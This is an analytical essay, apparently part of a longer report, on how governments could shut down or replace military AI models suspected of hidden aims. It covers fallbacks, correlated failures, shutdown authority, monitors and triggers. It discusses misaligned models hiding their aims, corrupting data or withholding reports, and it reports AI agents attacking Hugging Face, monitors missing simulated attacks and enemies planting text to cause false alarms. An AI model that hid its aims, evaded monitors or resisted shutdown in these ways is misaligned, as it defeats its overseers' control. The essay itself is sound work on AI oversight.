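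[R + (1 − q)(T − R)]v + c.

In the earlier example with a 70 percent fallback and a six-month gap, a recovery time of 30 days raises the loss from 74 units to 95.

### Five kinds of fallback

The quickest fallback is a second model that runs in parallel. It receives the same inputs as the first, and the software shows users one model's answers or compares the two. Switching takes minutes because it only changes which answers people see. The office pays for roughly twice the computing, and it needs security approval and working prompts for both models. GenAI.mil comes fairly close to this for routine work, since a user who loses one chat model can open another. Maven may have had something similar. According to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, Maven fed data to Claude "and other large language models" for tasks such as identifying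 possible targets. It is unclear whether any of those models could have done all of Claude's work.

A cheaper design keeps the second model installed and tested but gives it no live work. Engineers approve it for the network, adapt the prompts and reserve enough servers in advance. After a shutdown order, they run a last check and move the work over, which might take hours or a few days. This design fails when the preparation is out of date. Kane and Chaudhry point out that generative models change constantly, so testing a system once and then using it for years no longer works. A backup model that passed its tests in January may also have the wrong prompts by June because the office has changed how it works.

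A second vendor that is only under contract is a much slower fallback. The contract settles the price and terms, but engineers still have to install the model, get it approved, connect it to the data and rewrite the prompts. This usually takes months. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reports that OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it even for unclassified work.

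An office can also go back to an older or simpler system, such as a search tool that follows fixed rules or a vision model without a language model on top. If the old system still runs and receives data, people can return to it within a day. It will do less, but it is unlikely to share a hidden aim with a modern language model. The usual problem is that someone has switched it off to save money. Maven replaced at least six older systems, according to Croxton, and each can serve as a fallback only if somebody has kept it working.

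Finally, people can do the work with paper or ordinary software. They need practice, because unused skills fade, and records they can read without the model. They can start the same day, but they will get much less done. MeriTalk describes an agent that cut the time to produce a report for the World Cup security task force from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Without the agent, the same people would finish about 7.5 percent as many reports in the same time. In the 101st Airborne's cyber workflow, where the agent cut 100 hours of work to 15, people would finish 15 percent as much. That may still be enough if only a small share of the work is essential and someone can tell which part.

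### Making models easier to exchange

A common interface lets an office's software send every request in one standard format, which a small adapter translates for whichever model is in use. Engineers can then replace the model without rebuilding everything around it. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) orders program managers to require such interfaces, with documentation good enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. The rule is sensible because the government would otherwise need the cooperation of the firm it was replacing.

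Some agencies want to go further and let software choose the model. MeriTalk's *VA OIG Plans Hybrid AI Platform to Control Token Spending* describes a platform planned by the inspector general's office at the Department of Veterans Affairs. To save money, it would send routine tasks, such as transcribing interviews, to cheap open-weight models and harder tasks to more expensive ones. A platform like this could also drop a distrusted model from every task with one change of settings. It does not exist yet, and the office has given no date for it. It would also add a weak point, because an office that reached all its models through one piece of software would lose access to them all if that software failed.

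A common interface makes models easy to connect, but it doesn't ensure that their answers are equally good. In Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a contractor complains that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query, whereas Claude was "the best". This is one contractor's opinion, and the Pentagon's technology chief later praised Grok. An office can find out whether a substitute is good enough only by testing it on the office's own work, and a common interface makes that testing easier.

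### One supply office, two designs

A hypothetical supply office has 40 staff and receives 1,000 requests for spare parts a day. A language model reads each request, checks it against stock and maintenance records, ranks it by urgency and drafts the order. The office has set its minimum acceptable service at 300 requests a day, which covers all the urgent ones. It is then told to shut the model down on suspicion that the model has hidden aims.

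In the first version, the office has prepared. Administrators revoke the model's accounts, and a clerk exports the open requests from the stock database, which works without the model. Twenty-five of the staff practice the manual method one day a month, and each can handle 12 requests a day, so the office processes 300 on the first day. Two colleagues start checking the orders the model drafted last week, since a misaligned model could have added false ones.

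The office also has a second model installed. On the second day the staff test it on old requests whose correct answers they know. It does well enough to start live work on the third day. At first it handles only 800 requests a day, because the clerks check its answers more often than they checked the old model's. By the end of the month they trust it enough to return to 1,000 a day.

In the second version, the office's only preparation is a contract with another vendor. Only five people remember the manual method, so the office processes 60 requests on the first day. They teach the others, and output climbs steadily to 300 a day over 20 days. It stays there for another 100 days, until the new vendor's model is approved and connected to the data.

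| | Prepared office | Office with only a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery time | Same day | 20 days |
| Second model starts live work | Day 3 | Day 121 |
| Requests left undone | 7,000 | 86,400 |
| Loss in days of normal output | 7 | 86 |

If the possible harm equals 1,000 days of output and switching itself causes no further loss, the prepared office should shut the model down once the chance of danger exceeds 0.7 percent, and the other office should do so once it exceeds 8.6 percent.

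Both offices would give up some work altogether. A speaker at the conference that MeriTalk covered imagined an AI system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records to predict which units will have readiness problems over the next 60 days. Clerks with 12 requests each to process would have no time to make such predictions, and the minimum service does not include them.

Real supply agencies are far larger. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) reports that the Defense Logistics Agency handles roughly 13 billion transactions and supports at least $55 billion of supply activity a year. No staff could do that by hand, so any fallback would have to be mostly older software. But the agency can tolerate longer outages in some jobs than in others. Some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and deliver, so a three-week delay in ordering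 them would matter much less than a three-week delay in finding a part already on a shelf.

### When both models fail for the same reason

The prepared office depends on its second model being usable, and the reason for shutting down the first may also rule out the second. Suppose each model has a probability p of being unusable when the office needs it. If their failures have nothing to do with each other, both are unusable with probability p². If the failures have a correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they always come together, the probability is

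p² + rp(1 − p).

If each model has a probability p = 0.1 of failing and r is the correlation between their failures, the probability that both fail is 0.01 when r = 0 and 0.055 when r = 0.5. But once an office has shut down its first model because it failed, the chance that the second is unusable too is that joint probability divided by p, which equals p + r(1 − p). This is 10 percent when r = 0 and 55 percent when r = 0.5, so a spare that looks 90 percent reliable may have only a 45 percent chance of working when the office needs it.

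If the second model is unusable, the office stays at 300 requests a day until it finds another replacement. If that takes 120 days, it loses 84 days of output instead of 7. Its expected loss from a shutdown is then about 15 days without correlation and 49 days with it. Either way, the trained clerks get the urgent requests done on the first day.

Two models from competing companies can fail together if they depend on the same cloud provider, platform or records. Every language model in Maven, for example, reaches the office through the same platform. The Defense Logistics Agency's chief information officer says the agency is moving to "a single authoritative source of data" so that staff don't have to consult various systems. This should reduce errors, but if a misaligned model corrupted that source, a second model and the clerks would both work from false stock figures.

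Models from different companies can also fail together because they are trained in similar ways. Developers use much of the same public text and similar methods, such as rewarding a model for answers that people or other models rate highly. If such a method leads one model to please its testers while pursuing something else, it could do the same to another. There seems to be no published estimate of r for hidden aims in the leading models. I expect r is close to zero when a government drops a model over a contract dispute, and much higher when it drops one because of a flaw in a common training method. A spare model that would be an excellent fallback in a contract dispute could therefore be a poor one if the first model is misaligned.

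Adding vendors gives little protection against failures that disable every model at once. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of such a failure, and each model's own faults bring its total chance of failing to 10 percent. Going from two models to eight then lowers the chance that all of them fail only from about 5.3 percent to about 5 percent. Adding trained clerks to the two models instead, who fail 10 percent of the time for unrelated reasons, lowers the chance of total failure to about 0.5 percent. The clerks do less work than a model would, but they protect the minimum service much better than another vendor does.

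### How other fields practice

Software companies test their fallbacks by causing failures on purpose. Netflix, which runs its video service on Amazon's cloud, built a program called Chaos Monkey that switches off its own servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to fix what breaks. Because any server may fail without warning, the engineers build the service to keep running without it. Netflix later practiced moving its customers away from a whole region of Amazon's data centers. When part of Amazon's cloud failed in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption and credited these exercises. A government would find such tests harder, because a clerk cannot replace a language model as exactly as one server replaces another. A failed drill could also do more harm in an army than at a video service, so an army would have to start by switching off its AI in training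 exercises and at headquarters that are not busy.

Most large power stations need electricity to run their own pumps and controls, so they cannot restart on their own after a grid-wide blackout. Grid operators therefore pay certain stations, often hydroelectric dams or small gas turbines, to be able to start without outside power. These "black start" stations supply the larger ones, and engineers reconnect the grid piece by piece. American reliability standards require operators to test each black-start unit at least once every three years without power from the grid.

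An office that relies on AI can have the same circular dependency. If it keeps its emergency procedures in a library that staff search through a chatbot, they may be unable to find the instructions for working without the chatbot. Staff would discover this within minutes in a drill with the chatbot turned off.

A fallback that passes its tests may still fail in an emergency, because the conditions that make it necessary can also disable it. In February 2021, a severe freeze brought the Texas grid within minutes of collapse, and more than half of its black-start units, the generators meant to restart the grid after a blackout, had trouble during the same freeze. A backup AI model that passes its tests in an ordinary week might similarly fail in a war, when the load is several times higher and an enemy is trying to deceive it.

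The US Navy's return to celestial navigation shows that an institution can recover a skill it has dropped. The Naval Academy removed the subject from its formal curriculum in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was so much more accurate. It resumed teaching the basics in 2015, largely out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellites. A navigator with a sextant can usually locate a ship to within a mile or two, which is too imprecise for guiding a missile but good enough for crossing an ocean. The method can't be jammed, though it requires a clear sky. The Navy could still find teachers because other institutions, such as the Merchant Marine Academy, had never stopped teaching it. If every headquarters adopted the same AI system at about the same time, there might be no institution left to teach the older methods.

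The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and similar firms to plan for losing a technology supplier. They must have an exit strategy for every outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. Each plan has to identify alternatives and explain how the firm would move the service and its data elsewhere, and the firm has to test the plan sufficiently and review it periodically. Firms must also set recovery times for their functions and consider whether they rely too much on one supplier.

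A defense ministry could copy most of this, but its exit plan would have to work without the old system from the first hour. The act requires contracts to include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps working. That works well for a contract dispute, and the Pentagon's removal of Claude followed much the same pattern, but it doesn't help overseers who want a suspect model off the network immediately.

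### What has the Pentagon tested?

The Pentagon widened its list of AI vendors from one to eight when it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. According to Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026), the aim was an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". Emil Michael gave reporters a different reason, that the industry's leader changes every month. Both are good reasons to have more vendors. Contracts and quick approvals can be enough for a ministry that wants the best model each month, but a fallback also requires practice in switching.

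The eight vendors also can't all replace one another. In an opinion piece for Federal News Network, the technology researcher Roslyn Layton describes them as suppliers of different layers: OpenAI and Google provide leading models, Reflection open-weight models, Nvidia computing hardware, SpaceX connections, and Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon large-scale deployment. The layers overlap more than this suggests, since Grok and Nvidia's Nemotron are models too. Still, a cloud service can't replace a language model, and if two models run on the same cloud, its failure would stop both. Layton expects the arrangement to give the Pentagon more negotiating power but concedes that it makes integration harder.

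The removal of Claude showed that other models could take over classified work, including Maven's, within about seven months while the old model kept running. It did not test a sudden loss. Military Times reports that in March some users were stalling and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. Some of the delay may therefore have come from people who did not believe the order would last, and a drill would have shown how much of it was technical.

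Official policy covers acquiring models in much more detail than operating without them. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June, attributes "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" to earlier administrations. It tells agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly and to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that troops depend on. It also orders standard methods for testing AI systems. These measures protect the government if a vendor withdraws, but the public text does not require any agency to keep a fallback, set a recovery time or practice a switch.

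The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to include recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but the phrase appears nowhere else in the public text. The classified annex that the memorandum orders may cover it. Kane and Chaudhry note that the public text names no office to make sure that systems are reliable and controllable, and directs no money to the task.

The Pentagon's strategy may even discourage drills without AI. Under it, exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate AI" will face a funding review, so a commander who wants to practice planning a campaign by hand has a reason not to. An exercise that starts with AI and loses it on the second day would presumably meet the requirement. No public record seems to describe an exercise in which a headquarters lost its language models without warning and someone measured how long it took to recover. The Pentagon might well keep such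 results secret, since an enemy could learn from them how much damage an attack on the system would do. The public evidence shows that the Pentagon has bought alternatives to a single vendor, but not that it can work without language models.

### Removing the most dangerous functions first

Overseers who lack a good fallback can still withdraw a system in stages. They start with functions that could do great harm but provide little value, such as sending orders or changing software without human approval. Next they cut access to data that the remaining work doesn't need, and finally they remove the functions that people would miss most. This works only if engineers give each function its own account and permissions in advance, so that administrators can cut off one without breaking the rest.

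Suppose a full shutdown would cause a loss of 164 units and the possible harm is 1,000. Suspending only the system's unsupervised actions would cause a tenth of that loss and prevent 60 percent of the harm. Overseers should therefore suspend those actions once the chance of danger exceeds 2.7 percent, compared with 16.4 percent for a full shutdown. Shutting down the rest would then cause the other 90 percent of the loss but prevent only 40 percent of the harm, so the threshold for doing so rises to 37 percent.

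This result is right if the estimates are accurate, but overseers may misjudge which functions are dangerous. For example, a model that only summarizes intelligence cannot send an order, but it can leave out a report that would have led officials to stop one. A misaligned model might also take the first stage as a warning of the next. The first stage should therefore come without notice and remove all of the model's ability to act on its own, even if the later stages take months.

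### What readiness costs

A spare model occupies expensive servers that could be doing other work. A common interface can slow work down, since it may support only the features that all the models share, and practice days take time from the job. If the supply office loses the equivalent of 10 days of output a year to practice days and its second model, and preparation saves 79 days in a shutdown, then preparation saves more than it uses on average if the chance of a shutdown in any year is above about one in eight. Many officials would put the chance lower, but this calculation leaves out the harm that preparation allows the office to prevent. At a 5 percent chance of danger, the unprepared office would keep the model running and accept an expected harm of 50 days, while the prepared office would shut it down and lose 7.

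Each extra system also needs to be secured. If two models each have an independent 5 percent chance of being dangerous, there is nearly a 10 percent chance that at least one of them is, so an office that runs both in parallel with full access takes on almost twice the risk of running one. It can avoid most of the added risk by keeping the second model disconnected from live data until it is needed, but recovery then takes longer. The prediction about which units will have readiness problems raises a similar concern, because a model can produce a secret that none of its source documents contains. A second model with the same records gives a spy another place to ask for it.

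A spare AI system that nobody uses is hard to keep funded. Under the Pentagon's strategy, decisions about which AI capabilities to fund and which to retire will rest mainly on measures of use and of effect on the mission. A disconnected spare would score close to zero on both every month until it was needed. An office could protect the spare by sending it a tenth of ordinary requests, with access only to the records those requests need. The spare would then have users to defend it, current prompts and a record of its errors. The office would have to accept somewhat worse answers on that tenth of its work, and somewhat more risk than a disconnected spare would pose.

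## Who can order a shutdown, and what would hold them to it?

The supply office with trained clerks and a spare model could manage without its main model, but someone still has to order the shutdown. Several parties could stop a model that a state uses, but most have no legal right to, and the officials who do usually need the system. The example in the table is Claude inside Maven.

| Who | What they could do | What limits them |
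|---|---|---|
| Developer (Anthropic) | Withhold new versions | Cannot reach a copy on a closed network |
| Cloud company | Switch off the servers | Its contract with the government |
| Platform operator (Palantir) | Disconnect the model from its software | Its contract with the government |
| Agency (the Pentagon) | Close accounts and withdraw permission to run | Needs the model's work |
| President | Order every agency to stop | Relies on the agencies for advice |
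| Court | Suspend or cancel unlawful orders | Acts only when someone sues |
| Congress | Ban a product or refuse to fund it | Is slow and may not know secret facts |

A US federal computer system needs an authorization to operate, which a senior agency official signs and can withdraw. CISA can order civilian agencies to disconnect dangerous software, as it did with SolarWinds Orion, but it has no such power over the military or the intelligence agencies. The defense secretary and the director of national intelligence oversee the security of those agencies' systems. Within the executive branch, then, only the president and the Pentagon's leaders can order the Pentagon to stop using a model.

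In 2017 Congress banned the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from federal computers, though the Department of Homeland Security had already told civilian agencies to remove them. Courts mostly review what others have ordered, as Judge Lin did with the orders against Anthropic. No one seems to have asked an American court to stop the military from using a model on the grounds that the model itself was dangerous. Anyone who sued would probably need secret evidence to prove the danger.

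### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Weapons under the directive must have "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions". A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask the operator before continuing. The directive also repeats the "governable" principle that the Pentagon adopted for its AI in 2020, which requires engineers to build AI so that people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

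These rules require an off switch but don't oblige anyone to use it. The directive does not define how much unintended behavior is too much, or who decides. It is more detailed about repair. Testers must show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct its behavior. Three senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service, but the deputy defense secretary can waive this review if the military need is urgent.

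The directive may not cover Maven. It excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, but it covers weapon systems that find and rank targets for an operator to choose from. Lawyers could therefore dispute whether targeting software is part of a weapon or only supplies information to one. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole software chain behind a strike as a weapon system would require a new definition.

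Once the rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act take effect, the people who oversee such a system must be able to halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. High-risk systems include software that helps decide who receives public benefits. If an office has reason to think its system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the regulator, and the regulator can order the system's withdrawal. But the act excludes systems that serve only military, defense or national security purposes. A government that used the same model for welfare claims and for targeting might therefore have to suspend it in the welfare office, though the act would not require the army to do the same.

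In June 2026 the White House memorandum on AI in national security ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed on September 3, but the 2023 version still seems to be in force.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defense bill that would require ways to intervene in or terminate a system's operation, and fail-safe mechanisms that let people take manual control. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses, and assess how AI affects essential military skills. The office that would check whether the systems work as intended faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. A House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, but even the Senate draft, as Liang describes it,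 does not specify when commanders must stop a system. On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers.

### Should the vendor have a switch?

The White House memorandum focuses more on preventing others from stopping the system. It directs agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. No one may materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether a company could keep an off switch that works only with the government's consent.

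The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, links this provision to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in an analysis relayed by Fudan University. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), expects the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements. Agency heads must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against those policies, as far as the law permits. The National Law Review explains to contractors that the D.C. Circuit has upheld Anthropic's supply chain designation, so a vendor that insisted on its own shutdown switch might also risk being designated.

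The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has been drafting a contract clause for AI. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, an early draft would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a contractor's AI system for any lawful purpose and overridden the contractor's own terms. A June redraft pulled back from that license, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The redraft also requires the government to give a contractor written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending the contract for cause. This need not delay a shutdown, because an agency can stop using a model while the contract is still in force.

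A shutdown switch held by the developer protects the public from a dangerous model that officials depend on too much to stop, but it also lets a private company disable part of an army. The developer usually knows its model better than any customer does, may learn of a fault from another customer first, and does not need to see the army's target lists to act. However, voters did not choose the company's directors, an enemy could steal access to the switch or blackmail someone who holds it, and the company might use it in a contract dispute.

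In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for an Israeli military unit. The Guardian had reported that the unit used Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft acted over its terms of service, and nobody claimed the software had malfunctioned. People who oppose mass surveillance may be glad the company could do this, but any defense ministry could see that a foreign supplier had decided what an intelligence unit may do. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere, so the cutoff may have done it little harm.

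The switch would also be less useful for safety than it sounds. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it would probably not have noticed if the model had begun to misbehave there. A vendor would need reports from classified networks to use a switch well, and few armies would provide them. The vendor would also lose revenue by using the switch.

There are good reasons, then, not to let the vendor shut the system down. But that leaves the decision to officials who depend on the system, and the public text of the memorandum creates no other body to make it. A vendor could instead be required to report dangerous faults to an authority that can order a shutdown and does not use the system itself.

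### An authority that does not need the system

In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The plant stayed closed for about two years, and its owner had to get electricity from elsewhere. The commission could give the order more easily because it did not have to supply the missing power.

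An outside authority can correct for a ministry that weighs only its own losses. In the example with a weak fallback, a shutdown is justified once the chance of danger passes 16.4 percent. Suppose only 300 of the 1,000 units of possible harm would fall on the ministry and the rest on civilians or other offices. If the ministry ignored the harm to others, it would not shut the system down until the chance of danger passed 55 percent.

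But an authority blamed for accidents and never for missed targets may be too quick to act. If it gave the loss from a shutdown only a fifth of its true weight, it would act at 3.3 percent. It should therefore have to answer for unnecessary shutdowns as well as accidents. It would also need security clearances and its own technical staff, because otherwise it would learn about the system only from the people who want to keep it.

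### Triggers and expiry dates

A trigger fixed in advance leaves officials less room to delay, whoever makes the decision. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It explains that a promise alone may not be enough, because a country's decision-makers and their aims change, and because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise if the country seems to benefit. A defense minister's pledge to shut down a model after a serious breach would have both weaknesses, since her successor may not share her worries and the public may prefer to keep the system.

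US banking law has had a firmer kind of trigger since 1991. Once a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses, falls to 2 percent of its assets, regulators have 90 days to take the bank over or document why another course would be better. Congress's auditors found in 2011 that the law had not prevented widespread losses in the financial crisis, partly because a bank's reported capital tends to fall only after the bank is in trouble. An AI trigger that required proof of serious harm would also come late. A trigger based on an unapproved network connection or a refused audit would come earlier but cause more false alarms.

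If an authorization has an expiry date, someone has to sign for the system to continue after that date, so it can be stopped without any evidence of danger. Under an open-ended authorization, an official who wants to stop the system has to propose it and defend the disruption. The White House memorandum uses expiry dates for vendors. If an agency needs a company that has repeatedly acted against the policy, the agency's head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days. The memorandum doesn't specify whether the agency may grant another exception the following year.

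Lawmakers can get into the habit of renewing an expiring power when officials depend on it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Officials call it irreplaceable, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In 2020 Congress let another surveillance power, Section 215 of the Patriot Act, lapse. By then the National Security Agency had given up the best-known program under it, a vast collection of phone records. Dependence probably doesn't fully explain why Congress treated the two powers differently, because President Trump had also threatened to veto the renewal of Section 215.

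A government could make renewal depend on a successful drill. Every six months, for example, an office would have to show that it can do 70 percent of its work without the model and install a replacement within ten days. That would keep the threshold for a shutdown near 2.3 percent and give the office a reason to keep its clerks in practice. An office that failed would be the least able to do without the system, so its superiors would want to waive the rule. Barring the office from moving more work onto the model until it passes might be a better penalty.

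Pentagon rules can also favor approval over refusal. In September Hegseth signed a memo on drone defenses, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The memo uses time-limited approvals to get equipment into service sooner, and it requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation. This makes sense for equipment that troops need urgently. If the Pentagon applied the same rule to AI models, approving a doubtful model would be easier than refusing it.

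### Shutdown by default

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that staff must pause an agent's activity unless they identify an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes, Axios reported in September. The alerts come from an AI monitor that reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and notifies staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. OpenAI estimates that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing what the attack looked like.

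Such a rule only works if the monitor detects the danger. Anthropic tested its own monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time but never caught 20 others. The attacks were designed for the test, so the monitor might do better against ordinary misbehavior. But an automatic shutdown that relied on it could fail to trigger if a model hid its aims well.

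Thirty minutes may also be too long in a war. At the pace of the first day of strikes on Iran, a targeting staff would receive about 20 targets while responders investigated the alarm. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting guidance from April in which the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Pentagon says that a human is always involved in critical decisions. If AI began to act first, people would have to put its orders on hold as soon as an alarm sounded and investigate afterwards.

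False alarms would then waste work. Suppose that in peacetime the monitor raises one false alarm a week, responders clear nine out of ten in time, and each of the others stops the system for half a day. With the weak fallback, these stoppages waste about 2 units of work a year. If the monitor catches half of all real dangers and the possible harm is 1,000 units, the rule is worthwhile when the yearly chance of danger is above about 0.4 percent.

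In a war, the monitor might raise a false alarm every day because the model meets so much unfamiliar material, and overworked responders might clear only half of these alarms in time. The system would then be off for a quarter of the year. If the war also tripled the system's daily value, the pauses would lose about 219 units. The rule would then be worthwhile only if the chance of danger exceeded 44 percent, or about 15 percent if the war also tripled the possible harm.

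An enemy could cause some of these alarms on purpose. It could plant text in documents that it expects the army to capture, so that a model reading them appears to be planning sabotage, and then attack during the pause. A known trigger can also change behavior without an enemy. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced a rule that halted trading for the day if share prices fell 7 percent. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the halt, and regulators suspended the rule after four days.

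An army could require two independent warning signs before an automatic shutdown. If each sign wrongly appears 1 percent of the time, both will wrongly appear only 0.01 percent of the time. But if each appears in half of all real dangers, both will appear in only a quarter. The army might do better to let a single sign suspend the most dangerous functions, such as sending orders, and require both for a full shutdown. MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, already sells a switch for partial stops. It blocks the credentials that agents use, and can halt one request, one agent or a customer's whole account.

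Commanders would also need a way to override a false alarm in the middle of a battle. If an override expired after a few hours and was recorded by an authority outside the chain of command, a commander could keep the system running through an attack but not for the rest of the war.

Another proposal would build the expiry date into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid license. The chips would stop unless someone renewed the license, so no official would have to order the shutdown. Officials could hardly evade such a rule, but an enemy that prevented the renewal could disable the army's AI. Licenses for military chips might therefore need to last for months, which would make them much less useful for shutting down a system in an emergency.

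### The plan Switzerland did not use

Governments have written detailed plans for shutting down institutions they depend on. After the 2008 financial crisis, they required the largest banks to prepare for their own failure. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, the Swiss regulator FINMA would have wiped out the shareholders and turned tens of billions of francs of the bank's bonds into new shares. The bank could then have kept serving its customers while it was restructured.

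In March 2023 customers were withdrawing money from Credit Suisse so fast that the bank was unlikely to survive another week. The authorities had the plan ready but instead arranged for UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, to buy it for 3 billion francs. The government used emergency powers to let the merger go ahead without a shareholder vote, promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed loans from the central bank.

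FINMA considered the plan workable but thought a merger was less likely to spread panic. Silicon Valley Bank had failed in California nine days earlier, and no government had ever used such a plan on a bank of Credit Suisse's size. Finance Minister Karin Keller-Sutter said afterwards that the plan was legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage.

Critics replied that if Switzerland would not use its plan in a real crisis, investors had little reason to believe that any government would use its own. The merger also left the country with a single giant bank, which had assets about twice the size of the Swiss economy and would be even harder to wind up. Credit Suisse's shareholders received 3 billion francs while holders of some of its riskier bonds lost about 16 billion, even though bondholders normally expect to be paid before shareholders.

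The authorities may well have made the right choice that weekend. The plan gave them an option without obliging them to use it, and they found another that seemed less painful. The plan may also have helped them get the merger, because Credit Suisse's board knew that carrying it out would probably leave shareholders with nothing. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, concluded that the planning had given Switzerland a workable alternative to the merger.

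A government that suspected a flaw in its main AI model would probably try something similar and give the work to a rival model. The rival might have the same flaw, though, and the government would then depend more on one supplier.

The bank run also forced the Swiss authorities to decide, because they expected Credit Suisse to collapse if they did nothing before markets opened on Monday. A suspect AI model would go on producing useful work, so its overseers could put off the decision indefinitely. An authorization that expired would at least give them a deadline.
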